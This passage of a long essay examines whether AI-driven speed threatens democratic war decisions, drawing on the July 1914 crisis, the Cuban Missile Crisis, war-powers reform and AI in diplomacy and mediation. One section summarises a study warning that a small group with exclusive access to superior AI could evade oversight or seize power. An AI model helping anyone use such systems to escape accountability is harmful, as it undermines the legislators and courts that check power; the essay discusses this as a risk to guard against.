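The public's verdict took longest, coming after just over eight months in the midterm elections, when Trump's party lost both chambers. Even then, the Senate's next vote was less favourable to ending the war than its September vote, because the new members would not take their seats until January. But the old Congress still had some power over spending. Government funding was due to run out on 11 December, and two House Democrats said they would oppose any new package that didn't bar spending on offensive operations in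 Iran.

### Whether democracies choose better wars

If deliberation improves decisions about war, democracies should win more of the wars they start. Dan Reiter and Allan Stam tested this in *Democracies at War* (2002), using wars from 1816 to 1987. Democracies won 93 per cent of the wars they started, while dictatorships and mixed regimes won about 60 per cent. When attacked, democracies won 63 per cent, and the other regimes won 40 per cent or less.

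Reiter and Stam give two main reasons why democracies tend to win their wars. First, elected leaders avoid wars they don't expect to win because they expect a defeat to remove them from office, and open debate gives them better information about the enemy and their own forces. Second, democracies' soldiers show more initiative and better leadership. Reiter and Stam did not find that democracies win by producing more weapons or attracting more allies.

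In *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?* (2009), Alexander Downes argued that these results depend on how Reiter and Stam sorted the data. They left out draws and did not separate countries that joined a war later from those that started it or were its first targets. After Downes changed both, democracies were no longer significantly more likely to win. Reiter and Stam defended their choices in a reply later that year. The dispute is hard to settle because democracies started only about 15 of the wars in the original comparison. Counting three of their victories as draws would cut their success rate from 93 to 73 per cent.

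Downes also showed how the prospect of facing voters can push a democratic leader into a bad war. Some of Johnson's advisers warned him in 1965 that escalation in Vietnam might fail. He escalated anyway, partly because he feared that losing South Vietnam would cost him the support he needed for his domestic reforms.

So it isn't safe to say that democracies win because they deliberate. Even if Reiter and Stam are right, haste would weaken only part of their explanation. A president who decides in an hour still has to face voters if the war fails, but loses the weeks of open debate in which somebody might have warned that it would fail.

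### What autocrats don't hear

The argument that democracies will fall behind assumes that autocracies decide faster and benefit from it. Autocracies can skip steps, and the Blavatnik School of Government commentary gives the hypothetical example of China adopting an AI model for surveillance on a Monday and running it nationwide by Friday. But it says such systems often fail because nobody independent examines them, and cites Covid-tracking apps whose false positives kept people in lockdown.

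Argentina's three-man military junta set the date for invading the Falklands only about a week ahead and confined the planning to a small circle. The junta expected Britain to protest but not to fight. A legislature or a free press might have questioned that assumption, especially since losing the islands would have badly damaged Britain's prime minister politically. Britain recaptured the islands in ten weeks, and the junta's leader, General Galtieri, fell from power within days.

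Fear also keeps bad news from autocrats. In March 2022 American officials said that Vladimir Putin's advisers were too afraid to tell him how badly his army was performing in Ukraine. Advisers flatter democratic leaders too, but those leaders can read criticism in a newspaper the next morning.

Jessica Weeks found in *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014) that autocrats who answer to a powerful civilian party elite are about as careful in choosing wars as democratic leaders. Autocrats with nobody to restrain them start more conflicts and lose more often. Her findings suggest that much of the benefit of democratic deliberation comes from advisers who can punish a leader for failure, and such advisers can meet quickly.

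AI might help an autocrat with this problem, because a model has no career to protect and could report bad news that a general wouldn't. It could also check satellite images instead of relying on officers' reports. But frightened officials would still write many of the reports it uses, and they would probably choose its instructions too. If the model ended up repeating the autocrat's own assumptions, he would make the same mistakes sooner.

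### Ways for democracies to keep up

Legislators can authorise a response before a crisis and set limits on it. For example, they might let a navy automate interception but not retaliation. The Blavatnik School of Government commentary suggests a similar arrangement for adopting AI, in which expert bodies decide quickly within boundaries set by elected representatives and answer to auditors afterwards. Setting limits in advance suits automated self-defence, where there is no time to debate.

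But a crisis seldom matches what legislators had in mind when they granted the authority, and the executive decides what that authority covers. The key sentence of the 2001 authorisation had 60 words and no end date. Presidents later used it against Islamic State, a group that did not exist under that name in 2001, and officials in Trump's first term suggested that it might cover Iran. Narrower wording would prevent some of this but leave more emergencies uncovered.

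A small committee with security clearance can meet within an hour and hear secrets that 535 people could not keep. The Gang of Eight already does this, but its members can't discuss what they hear with colleagues or experts, and they have no vote. The executive can also act without notifying them, as it did before the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rubio alerted Gang of Eight before Iran attack*. Congress could require such a committee to approve a first strike and both chambers to vote within a few days. But eight senior politicians who hear only the government's case may be easy to persuade, and their approval could make it harder for the rest of Congress to refuse.

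Expiry dates on the authority for a war help mainly by changing which side has to win a vote. In the United States, opponents of a war in practice need two-thirds of both chambers of Congress to overcome a veto. If the authority ended automatically after 20 days, supporters would need a majority of both chambers to continue the war. An expiry date would also have ended the 2002 authorisation for Iraq, which Congress did not repeal until late 2025. Trump cited that authorisation when he ordered the killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in 2020.

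The 60-day limit was meant as an expiry date, but presidents have avoided it by disputing what counts as hostilities and when they end. Tess Bridgeman, a former White House lawyer, proposed at the Brookings meeting that Congress shorten the period dramatically, define hostilities, strengthen the cut-off of funds and give people the right to sue. These changes would need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority. An enemy might also try to hold out until the expiry date, and renewals can become routine. The Bundestag renews most German mandates every year and has never refused a government's request to send troops. That may be because governments ask only for what they expect it to approve, which would itself be a form of control.

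AI could also help legislators understand a question sooner. About ten days before the 2002 vote on the Iraq war, Congress received a secret intelligence estimate of more than 90 pages. It included dissent from the State Department's analysts, who doubted that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Washington Post later reported that no more than six senators had read beyond the five-page summary. An AI tool cleared for secret documents could have found the dissent in seconds and listed questions to ask. Legislators might still have ignored the dissent, since many had political reasons to vote for the war. Such a tool is also limited to analysing what the executive hands over.

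### Who can see the AI's advice

Ashley Deeks explains in *The Double Black Box* (2025) why legislators may find it hard to oversee AI in national security. Secrecy already hides much of what the military and intelligence agencies do. When those agencies use AI, their own officials may not understand how a system reached its answer, so even a committee with full clearance could question the right official and learn little. Courts, journalists and allied governments sometimes expose what legislators miss, but they face the same problem.

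Deeks has suggested treating the riskiest uses of AI somewhat like covert action, for which a president must approve each operation in writing and inform the intelligence committees. Legislators would then at least know which systems exist and who is responsible for them. In an article for United Nations University, Tshilidzi Marwala proposes that AI systems on weapons and sensors keep records that auditors can examine. When officials use AI for strategic advice, a useful record would contain the question they asked, the documents they supplied and every answer, including those they rejected. Otherwise an official could ask a model the same question five times and show Congress only the answer he liked.

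In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson and two colleagues raise a more serious danger, which is that a few people could gain exclusive access to AI much better at strategy, persuasion and cyberattack than anything their opponents have. A president's small circle might then be able to predict how legislators, judges and generals would react to each move, while those people had only ordinary advice. The circle could use this advantage to avoid oversight or, in the worst case, to seize power. They could do so without arguing that a crisis was too fast for debate, though that argument would be easy to make.

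This is a warning about what more capable AI would make possible. In 2026 the Pentagon still buys models from several companies that also sell to the public, so legislators can use similar ones. But legislators don't have the same secret documents, and a company or government could keep its strongest models to itself. Davidson and his colleagues therefore want several independent groups to have access to the most capable systems, along with rules against using them to gain power illegitimately. Wider access would make leaks and theft more likely, which is a real danger when the system holds war plans.

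Congress faced a milder version of this problem in the early 1970s, when it depended on the president's staff for budget forecasts. In 1974 it created the Congressional Budget Office to produce its own. A similar office for security could employ a few dozen cleared analysts, run the strongest models on the executive's documents and warn committees where the models' advice differs from the executive's. It would need a legal right to those documents, because otherwise the officials with the most to hide would decide what it could see.

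## What 1914 and the Cuban Missile Crisis show

People who warn that AI will rush leaders into war often point to two crises. In July 1914, telegrams and railway timetables seemed to bring Europe to war within days. In October 1962, President Kennedy's advisers had almost a week to persuade one another not to bomb Cuba. Both analogies assume that AI will have similar results because it resembles an earlier source of speed or leaves leaders similarly short of time.

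One can test such an analogy by asking what became faster, what stayed slow, and whether the mismatch caused the outcome. Causation is the hardest to establish, and writers who use these cases often skip it. If the same mismatch was present in several crises that ended peacefully, it can't fully explain the one that ended in war. It also matters whether the people who ran out of time would have decided differently if they'd had more.

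### The telegraph

The telegraph cut the time a British message took to reach Tokyo from months before 1870 to hours afterwards, according to *The Impact of the Telegraph on Anglo-Japanese Diplomacy during the Nineteenth Century*. Ministers still needed as long as before to read a message, consult colleagues and think. TheArticle's *How telegraphy reshaped international politics* quotes a senior mid-19th-century Foreign Office official who complained that the telegraph put everyone in a hurry and tempted officials to answer questions that needed more thought.

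The best-known complaint comes from a 1917 book by Ernest Satow, a retired British diplomat. Nicholas Carr's *Diplomacy by WhatsApp* quotes his claim that the telegraph and telephone "leave no time for reflection or consultation" and demand hasty decisions on vital matters. But Satow also saw a use for speed, and in his book he advised diplomats who thought their instructions were wrong to telegraph home and ask for changes.

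The war had grown out of the assassination of the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne on 28 June 1914. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia, sent it an ultimatum on 23 July and declared war on 28 July. Germany backed Austria-Hungary, and Russia backed Serbia. Over the next few days the German emperor, Wilhelm II, and his relative Nicholas II, the Russian tsar, exchanged telegrams in English, signed "Willy" and "Nicky". The table uses the times given in *The Willy-Nicky Telegrams* and leaves out the last two telegrams, sent on 1 August.

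| Sent | From | Main point |
|---|---|---|
| 29 July, 1.00 a.m. | Nicholas | Asks Wilhelm to stop Austria-Hungary from going too far |
| 29 July, 1.45 a.m. | Wilhelm | Says he is urging Austria-Hungary to reach an understanding with Russia |
| 29 July, 6.30 p.m. | Wilhelm | Suggests that Russia stay out of the war and warns against military measures |
| 29 July, 8.20 p.m. | Nicholas | Asks why the German ambassador's message had a very different tone |
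| 30 July, 1.20 a.m. | Nicholas | Says Russia decided on its current military measures five days ago |
| 30 July, 1.20 a.m. | Wilhelm | Says Russian mobilisation against Austria-Hungary endangers his mediation |
| 31 July | Nicholas | Says he can't stop his preparations but promises not to provoke anyone |
| 31 July | Wilhelm | Says Russia can still save the peace by stopping its preparations |

The first two telegrams crossed, but this did little harm because Wilhelm was already offering roughly what Nicholas was asking for. It is unclear whether the two sent on 30 July also crossed. *Cousins on the Brink* (Žukas, 2026) puts Wilhelm's at 3.30 that afternoon. That time fits the text better than an earlier one, because Wilhelm refers to what Nicholas had told him about mobilising. The telegrams of 31 July did cross, but by then the two governments wanted incompatible things, so faster delivery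 would hardly have helped.

The contents probably did more damage than the timing. According to Žukas, the historian Sidney Fay thought that news of Russia's military preparations angered Wilhelm, who believed he was mediating in good faith. The ambassador's harsher message also showed Nicholas that Germany was sending conflicting messages, which would have been just as confusing if they had arrived by post.

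One of the telegrams even delayed the war. Nicholas had already signed an order for general mobilisation. Hundreds of telegraph operators in St Petersburg were ready to send it across the empire, according to CircleID's *From Telegraph (1914) to Twitter (2014)* (2014). Within 20 minutes of receiving Wilhelm's message on the evening of 29 July, Nicholas cancelled the order and mobilised against Austria-Hungary alone. His foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, persuaded him to sign the general order again the next day.

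Historians disagree about whether the telegrams were sincere. Officials drafted or vetted much of the correspondence, and John Röhl, a biographer of Wilhelm, considers it a German attempt to shift the blame. Germany soon published the telegrams in *The German White-Book* (1914), and on its title page blamed Russia and its ruler for causing the war. In his survey of recent research, Žukas finds that most historians now treat the telegrams as a minor episode that briefly affected Russia's mobilisation but decided nothing.

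The number of messages added to the confusion. On 27 July 1914, the French ambassador to Russia wrote in his diary that the telegrams and calls were making his head spin. The historian David Nickles argues in *Under the Wire* that faster disputes led statesmen to make more emotional decisions, and that the public often pushed for war when a crisis developed quickly.

### Slow and absent leaders

For most of July 1914, however, Europe's leaders had plenty of time but used it poorly. Austria-Hungary took 25 days after the assassination to send its ultimatum. Germany promised its support in early July, and then most of its political leaders went on holiday. Wilhelm was cruising in the North Sea and didn't return to Berlin until 27 July. Jovan Kurbalija suggests in the CircleID article that the telegraph made absent leaders feel they were in control.

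Serbia gave a largely conciliatory reply to the ultimatum on 25 July, but Wilhelm did not study it until the morning of the 28th. He concluded that Austria-Hungary no longer had a reason for war and proposed that it occupy only the area around Belgrade as a guarantee. His chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, did not pass on the full message, and Austria-Hungary declared war the same day. If Wilhelm had been at his desk on 26 July, he might have intervened two days earlier. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *July Crisis*, its author, the historian T. G. Otte, puts much of the blame on the weakness and poor judgement of Europe's leaders.

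Deadlines got shorter as the 1914 crisis went on. Serbia had 48 hours to answer Austria-Hungary, France had 18 hours to answer Germany, and Germany had about five hours to answer Britain. The telegraph made such deadlines practical across long distances, but governments chose to set them, and had set short deadlines without it. In January 1850, before any telegraph cable crossed the English Channel, Britain gave Greece 24 hours to settle a list of claims or face a blockade.

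Slow messages can also start wars. The United States declared war on Britain on 18 June 1812, two days after the British government had announced that it would suspend the trade restrictions at the heart of the dispute. The news had not yet crossed the Atlantic. But slow communication seems to have helped avoid a war in 1898, when a French expedition occupied Fashoda, a fort on the Nile in territory that Britain wanted. TheArticle argues that France could back down because its commander there had no telegraph and couldn't stir up the French public with daily reports of his stand.

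The telegraph delivered messages faster than leaders could think them through, which probably made the last week of July 1914 worse. But there is little evidence that this caused the war, because leaders had days or weeks to think about the most damaging choices.

### Railway timetables

The railway analogy is stronger, because trains sped up the movement of armies as well as words. Mobilisation in 1914 worked roughly as follows:

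1. The government ordered mobilisation and called up its reservists.
2. Reservists reported to depots, where they collected uniforms and weapons.
3. Trains carried each unit towards the frontier on a timetable that the general staff had written in peacetime.
4. The army assembled near the frontier and either waited or attacked.

Once the trains were moving, changing the plan was difficult. Suppose, for illustration, that one line carries a train every half hour for ten days, or 480 trains. If a general diverts the hundredth train, its carriages won't return to the depot in time to serve as the two hundredth. The gun crews waiting for them will miss their place in the schedule, and their guns will arrive without them. The staff will have to rewrite much of the timetable while the trains are running.

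Each state also had a reason to start first. Gavin (2017) explains in *Crisis Instability and Preemption* that Germany expected to fight France and Russia together. Its plan, which dated back to General Alfred von Schlieffen, was to send most of the army west, defeat France quickly and then move troops east by rail before Russia was ready. Each day Germany waited while Russia mobilised made the plan less likely to work. Russia could mobilise without crossing its own frontier, but the German plan sent troops into neutral Luxembourg and Belgium almost at once.

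In *War by Timetable* (1969), the British historian A. J. P. Taylor explained the First World War through mobilisation timetables. He argued that no government had set out to start a general European war. In his account, leaders mobilised to threaten their opponents, as they had in earlier crises, and then found that the timetables left no room for bargaining. Henry Kissinger called the alliances and mobilisation schedules a "doomsday machine", according to History News Network's *How Nicky and Willy could have prevented World War I* (2014).

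Gavin describes how later research has weakened this view. Few historians now think the war was simply an accident. The faction around Austria-Hungary's chief of staff wanted to crush Serbia, and the government debated for more than three weeks before choosing to risk war. Germany promised support, and Russia decided not to let Serbia be humiliated, although it understood that a clash with Austria-Hungary would probably mean war with Germany. Leaders made these political choices before the trains began to move.

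Two incidents also suggest that the timetables left more room than Taylor thought. On 29 July, Nicholas cancelled a general mobilisation at the last minute, though two days later he told Wilhelm that stopping mobilisation was technically impossible. On 1 August, Wilhelm received a mistaken report that Britain might keep France out of the war, and told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east. Moltke replied that it couldn't be done. After the war, the general who had run Germany's military railways disputed this and published a plan for moving much of the army east. Nobody can test his plan now, but Moltke may have refused as much because he was attached to the original plan as because of the limits of the railways.

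Europe's powers had also been through four dangerous crises since 1905, two over Morocco and two in the Balkans, without a general war, even though they already had railways, telegraphs and mobilisation plans. Mobilisation timetables therefore didn't make war inevitable, but they may have made it more likely. Suppose the risk of general war in each crisis was 10 per cent without fast mobilisation and 20 per cent with it. The chance of four peaceful crises followed by a war would be about 6.6 per cent without fast mobilisation and 8.2 per cent with it. These figures are too close for us to tell from five crises whether railways doubled the danger.

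Gavin concludes that railways did not cause the war, although the belief that they would help an attacker win quickly made governments more willing to gamble. He also thinks institutions failed to adapt to the speed of the railways. Europe had no equivalent of the United Nations where rivals could meet, and allies often knew little of each other's plans. Within governments, civilian leaders and generals did not share information properly. Better institutions might have kept the crisis from spreading, though they couldn't have removed the rivalries behind it.

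Russia was planning to improve its railways, and German leaders feared that within a few years they would lose their advantage in speed. Some concluded that if war was coming anyway, it should come soon. This part of the railway story may apply to AI better than the timetables do. A government that expected a rival's AI to overtake its own might reason the same way, even in a slow-moving crisis.

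A modern staff would also find the danger harder to measure. Gavin, comparing railways with cyber weapons, notes that everyone could see a country's tracks and trains, whereas software is easy to hide. AI planning tools are hidden in the same way. The German staff could count Russia's railway lines, but a modern staff would have to guess how quickly its rival could plan, and might guess too high if it were frightened.

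### How six days changed the choice over Cuba

The Cuban Missile Crisis is a well-documented case of leaders changing their minds because they had time. It began when an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba.

| Date in 1962 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 October | The U-2 photographs the sites |
| 16 October | Kennedy learns of them and gathers his advisers |
| 21 October | By now he has chosen a naval blockade |
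| 22 October | He tells members of Congress, then the public |
| 24 October | The blockade takes effect |
| 26 October | The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, suggests removing the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba |
| 27 October | Khrushchev also asks the United States to remove its missiles from Turkey |
| 28 October | Khrushchev agrees to withdraw the missiles |
| 20 November | Kennedy lifts the blockade |

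Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, took part in the discussions. In *Thirteen Days* (1969), he recalled a general feeling at the start that an air strike on the missile sites was the only course. Recordings of the meetings show that he was more aggressive than he later suggested. According to *Why We Should Still Study the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Dobbs, 2008), he was a leading advocate of an invasion on the first day and wondered aloud about staging an incident as a pretext.

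Objections to an air strike grew over the next few days. The Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Introduction to The Presidential Recordings of John F. Kennedy, Volume 4* says that the CIA was not sure it had found all the missile sites, and that a surprise attack would have recalled Pearl Harbor. A blockade would stop more weapons from arriving, and if it failed, the president could still order an attack. Some military leaders, including General Curtis LeMay, kept pressing for force.

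Robert Kennedy later wrote that if President Kennedy and his advisers had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a very different course "filled with far more risks". A Harvard Kennedy School article on Robert Kennedy's papers reports that he had no doubt the president would have ordered an air strike if forced to choose in the first 48 hours. The papers include a draft speech that would have announced that the Air Force had carried out the strike.

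These are one participant's recollections, and *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2007) argues that the heroic picture of his role rests largely on his own memoir. But President Kennedy had said much the same two months after the crisis, in a *Television and Radio Interview* (American Presidency Project, 1962). He said that about 15 advisers frequently changed their minds over five or six days, and that they probably would not have chosen as prudently in the first 24 hours. Members of Congress who heard the evidence on 22 October suggested a different course, and he thought they would have come to agree with the one chosen if they had also had five days.

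Both Kennedy brothers had an interest in praising a process they had run. But the recordings support the central claim that the early discussion leaned towards bombing. The consequences of bombing are much less certain. Dobbs thinks Khrushchev might have accepted the humiliation or retaliated in Berlin.

An invasion would have been even more dangerous than the advisers thought. On 20 October the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told Kennedy that there were 6,000 to 8,000 Soviet technicians in Cuba. There were actually about 43,000 Soviet troops, with 98 tactical nuclear warheads that could have destroyed an American landing force. Kennedy did not know about the warheads during the 13 days of the crisis. The extra time led his advisers to a safer choice because they used it to think harder about what they already knew.

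They had that time mainly because they kept their discovery secret. The president met the Soviet foreign minister on 18 October without revealing it, so nobody in Moscow could set him a deadline. A leak could have ended the discussion on the second day, however fast the planners worked.

Time alone doesn't produce good decisions either. The CIA spent about a year preparing the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, which ended in disaster. Kennedy said in the same interview that his advisers had been unanimous about the invasion and wrong. He also complained that coordinating a reply to a Soviet document with his allies had taken many weeks, and warned that with such delays "you can wait while the world collapses".

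### Events that outran the White House

Dobbs argues that the greater danger in the Cuban Missile Crisis came from events that neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev controlled, though histories concentrate on the discussions in the White House. On 27 October an American U-2 on a mission near the North Pole lost its way and flew over the Soviet Union for about 90 minutes. Soviet fighters took off to shoot it down, and American fighters with nuclear weapons took off to protect it. Commanders took an hour and a half to tell McNamara, and neither he nor Kennedy knew about the fighters until the incident was over. The same day, a Soviet missile shot down another U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot.

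American communications were also overloaded. Emergency messages arrived four hours late, and messages in another urgent category took six or seven hours. On 24 October Kennedy thought the navy was about to intercept Soviet ships carrying missiles, but the ships were more than 500 miles away, and Khrushchev had turned them round more than a day earlier.

In these incidents, deliberation was quick enough, but the information reached the White House too late. AI that spotted the lost aircraft in the data or put urgent messages first could have made the crisis safer without giving Kennedy's advisers less time to deliberate, though it could not have stopped a pilot from getting lost.

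AI could have saved the most time in detecting the missiles. On the night of 19 September, a CIA informant in the port of Mariel saw what he described as rockets more than 20 metres long coming off a Soviet ship. Analysts dismissed his report, partly because, according to an official estimate published that day, putting such missiles in Cuba would not fit Soviet policy. Photographs proved him right 25 days later. A model that compared the length he reported with the lengths of known Soviet missiles might have helped warn Kennedy earlier, because the anti-aircraft missiles the analysts suspected were only half as long. But a model that gave more weight to the official estimate would have repeated the analysts' mistake.

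### A century of change in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse use the missile crisis in a thought experiment in which all the discoveries and inventions from 1925 to 2025 arrive in the decade after 1925. Scientists would have discovered nuclear fission in mid-1926 and tested an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The first people would have walked on the moon in 1929.

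They then speed up political events by the same factor. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The 13 days of the missile crisis shrink to 31 hours, and Kennedy decides how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum in 20 minutes. That last figure is loose. It corresponds to 3 hours and 20 minutes in the real crisis, but Kennedy took most of 27 October to answer Khrushchev's second message, which would shrink to about an hour. A more revealing example is the choice between an air strike and a blockade, which his advisers spent five or six days on. That would shrink to between 12 and 14 hours, well within the 24 hours that both Kennedys thought too short.

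If everything sped up equally, including human thought, people would notice no difference and history would take the same course. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore add a second version, in which technology advances at its historical pace but people are awake for only 1 hour and 40 minutes a day, about a tenth of the usual time. A century of inventions would still take a century, but people would have only ten years' worth of waking time to understand them, argue about them and write laws.

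This second version is better for testing the analogy with AI because it separates what becomes faster from what stays slow. It also makes clear that the argument is mainly about how much change people have to cope with, which need not shorten any single crisis.

Crises have not become shorter in step with advances in technology. Counting the first and last days, 13 days passed between Austria-Hungary's ultimatum in 1914 and Britain's declaration of war. The missile crisis also lasted 13 days, although by then the world had jet aircraft, satellites and nuclear missiles. Both sets of dates are partly arbitrary; the blockade of Cuba, for example, continued into November. The length of a crisis also depends on how quickly ships sail and how long each leader is willing to wait, among other things. AI would shorten some of these delays more than others. For example, using AI to design a faster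 ship would not speed up the ships already at sea.

Faster progress could still make crises more frequent, since each new weapon or shift in power gives states something to fight over. Suppose a government faces a serious two-week crisis every two years. It spends about 2 per cent of its time in crisis. If crises of the same length came ten times as often, that would rise to about 19 per cent. Leaders would still have two weeks for each decision, but they would be more tired and have less time for everything else.

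AI advisers could make up for part of the lost time. In the second version, they could work through the 22 hours and 20 minutes while everyone slept and have the main arguments ready when people woke. In 1962, a model might have listed the objections to an air strike on the first morning, but President Kennedy's advisers might not have accepted them that morning. Dobbs writes that Robert Kennedy moved between camps depending on signals from his brother and from Moscow, and no adviser could have supplied Moscow's signals early.

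MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that AI advisers might help significantly, but expect human brains and institutional schedules to remain bottlenecks. In their example, the US regulator held a key meeting on one of the first Covid-19 vaccines almost a month after its maker announced trial results, possibly because the law requires at least 15 days' public notice. Their argument is more convincing about brains than about schedules, because a legislature could shorten the notice period but not the time people need to understand a problem.

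They claim only that human decision-making would struggle to keep up with faster progress and that people should prepare for this now, not that faster progress would be worse overall. The thought experiment supports that claim, but it isn't a prediction that a president will have 20 minutes to answer an ultimatum.

### Learning from one crisis to the next

Leaders also reason by analogy, sometimes badly. Sir Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary, had helped contain the Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913 by chairing a conference of ambassadors in London. He proposed another on 26 July 1914, three days after Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia, but Germany refused. Grey seems to have expected the same method to work again, although this time Austria-Hungary was determined to fight and had Germany's backing.

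Kennedy took a different lesson from 1914. Earlier in 1962 he had read *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's history of how the First World War began, and he had it sent to American military bases around the world. Dobbs believes the book strengthened his determination to avoid a war that nobody could explain afterwards. Historians have since moved away from the idea that Europe stumbled into war, so Kennedy may have drawn useful caution from a doubtful analogy.

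Kennedy's success in the missile crisis later misled the planners of the Vietnam War. Clark Clifford, a later defence secretary, wrote that the crisis had deeply influenced them. They believed that carefully controlled escalation would make North Vietnam back down as Khrushchev had, but North Vietnam matched each American step. The planners had copied Kennedy's method without asking whether North Vietnam had the same reasons to give way.

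In June 1963, after the missile crisis, the two superpowers also agreed to set up a direct link between Washington and Moscow, which opened on 30 August and became known as the hotline. The link was a pair of teleprinter circuits, though it is popularly imagined as a red telephone. Written messages gave each side time to translate accurately and think before replying, and avoided the mistakes leaders might make while talking.

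The two cases suggest that the effect of speed depends on what it is used for. Fast messages gave Nicholas a reason to cancel an order in 1914, and would have helped Kennedy and Khrushchev clear up misunderstandings in 1962. The hotline was a faster telegraph, which makes it harder to blame the telegraph for the war in 1914. But fast mobilisation made an order harder to take back. The cases therefore don't show that faster technology by itself causes wars. They support using AI to speed up warnings, translation and messages between rivals, and being much more careful about using it to speed up actions that leaders can't reverse.

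Governments also need time to adapt after a crisis. The hotline between Washington and Moscow opened ten months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, which was quick for an agreement between enemies, and no comparable crisis occurred in between. If AI made crises ten times as frequent, governments might face the next one before they had fixed what went wrong in the last. They would then have to agree on more of their safeguards in advance.

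## AI in diplomacy and agreements on military AI

AI could also speed up parts of the negotiations in which rival governments try to agree on safeguards before a crisis. The quickest gains are in handling texts. A model can translate a draft in seconds, suggest wording for a disputed clause, compare two versions of a treaty, and search a long list of demands for trades that would suit both sides.

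Missing a difference between two versions of a treaty can have serious consequences. In 1889 Italy and Ethiopia signed a treaty at Wuchale in Italian and Amharic. The Amharic text allowed Ethiopia's emperor to deal with other powers through Italy, while the Italian text required him to. Italy used its version to claim a protectorate over Ethiopia, the emperor rejected the claim, and by the end of 1895 the two countries were at war. A modern AI model comparing the two texts would probably flag the mismatch before anyone signed.

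Some ambiguities in diplomatic agreements are deliberate. UN Security Council Resolution 242, passed after the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, calls in English for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict", without saying whether that means all of them. The French text reads more naturally as meaning all. The resolution passed partly because nobody settled the point, so software that clarified every vague phrase could make some agreements impossible.

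Other parts of diplomacy depend on delay. A leader who has publicly refused a demand often needs time before he can grant it without humiliation. In October 1962 Robert Kennedy privately told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey within four or five months, as long as Moscow never presented this as part of a bargain. The missiles were gone by the following April. Removing them immediately would have made the trade obvious.

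Allies and legislatures also need time. Negotiators took about 11 months to write New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, and it took another ten months to enter into force, in February 2011. American senators used some of those ten months to win promises of more money for nuclear weapons laboratories, which helped the treaty pass. If AI had halved the negotiating time, the whole process would still have taken a little over 15 months, instead of about 21.

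In *History of Diplomacy and Technology*, Kurbalija (2025) notes that diplomatic instructions sent by courier could take weeks or months to arrive, which gave governments time to deliberate and left envoys to make many decisions themselves. He also thinks that empathy, intuition and trust will remain irreplaceable in negotiations that use AI.

An experiment published in 2024 by Google DeepMind researchers and their colleagues gives some reason to doubt this. People in Britain discussed divisive policy questions in small groups, and 56 per cent of the time they preferred an AI system's statement of their common ground to one written by a human mediator. But the participants had no secrets to protect and little reason to lie about what they wanted.

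Most of the uses of AI that foreign ministries have made public involve working with text. In 2024 the US State Department gave its staff a chatbot, StateChat, which they use to translate, summarise and draft. The department also trained an algorithm to help declassify 25-year-old diplomatic cables, and in a trial its decisions matched those of human reviewers at least 97 per cent of the time. Germany's Foreign Office built a tool for searching the documents that countries submit to UN climate talks. Ukraine's foreign ministry has a computer-generated spokeswoman, Victoria Shi, but its staff write her statements. None of these examples shows a ministry using AI to advise a minister on what to concede in a negotiation, though a ministry that did so would have good reason to keep it secret.

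### Finding a trade

Suppose an island state and a mountain state are arguing over fishing rights and a road. The island state values the fishing at 7 and the road at 3, while the mountain state values the fishing at 3 and the road at 7. If they split both issues evenly, each gets half of 7 plus half of 3, or 5. If the island state takes all the fishing and the mountain state takes all of the road, each gets 7.

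Egypt wanted the Sinai peninsula back from Israel, which mainly wanted to keep Egyptian tanks away from its border. Their 1979 treaty met both aims by returning the land and keeping most of Egypt's army out of it. At Camp David the year before, American mediators had gone through about 23 drafts in 13 days. An AI model could have written that many in an hour, but the Egyptian and Israeli leaders would still have had to decide what they could accept.

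To find the trade, a mediating model would need information about how each state ranks the issues and roughly how much more it values one than another. It wouldn't need to compare the island state's 7 with the mountain state's 7, because the trade makes each state better off by its own measure. It would also need information about whether the issues can be separated, what each state expects if the talks fail, and who at home could block the deal. Speeches and budgets offer clues to all this, but only the governments know most of it.

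They have reasons to lie about it. The political scientist Steven Brams and the mathematician Alan Taylor devised a procedure, called adjusted winner, that a model could easily run:

1. Each state divides ten points between the issues.
2. Each issue goes to the state that gave it more points.
3. If one state is ahead on points, it hands over part of an issue until the two are level.

If both states are honest, each gets 7. Now suppose the island state knows the mountain state's values and pretends to care more about the road, giving 4 points to the fishing and 6 to the road. It still wins the fishing, by 4 points to 3, and the mountain state still wins the road, by 7 to 6. But the island state now appears to be behind by 4 points to 7, so the mountain state has to hand over a share *t* of the road:

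4 + 6*t* = 7(1 − *t*), so *t* = 3/13

The island state really gets 7 + 3 × 3/13, or about 7.7, and the mountain state gets about 5.4. So a state gains by lying if the other side is honest. If the mountain state also lies, giving 6 points to the fishing and 4 to the road, the model awards each state the issue it cares about less. The model calculates that each state gets 6, but each really gets 3, which is less than it would get if they split everything.

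Being honest about the fallback is also risky. If the mountain state learns that the island state would settle for anything above 4, it can offer 60 per cent of the fishing, worth 4.2 to the island state, and keep the rest, which gives it a total of 8.2. A government might therefore refuse to tell a mediating model its real limits, especially if the model belongs to a foreign company or the other side might hack it.

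One way to reduce the risk is for the model to propose complete packages, which each state privately accepts or rejects. The model reveals the answers only if both accept. AI could make this practical by generating hundreds of packages instead of a handful. But a state could still reject a good package in the hope of a better one. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no procedure can guarantee every worthwhile sale without an outside subsidy when the buyer and seller each hide what the object is worth to them and it is uncertain whether a sale would benefit both. International bargains are more complicated than a single sale, but states would have the same incentive to lie to a cleverer mediator.

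### From Cicero to rival strategists

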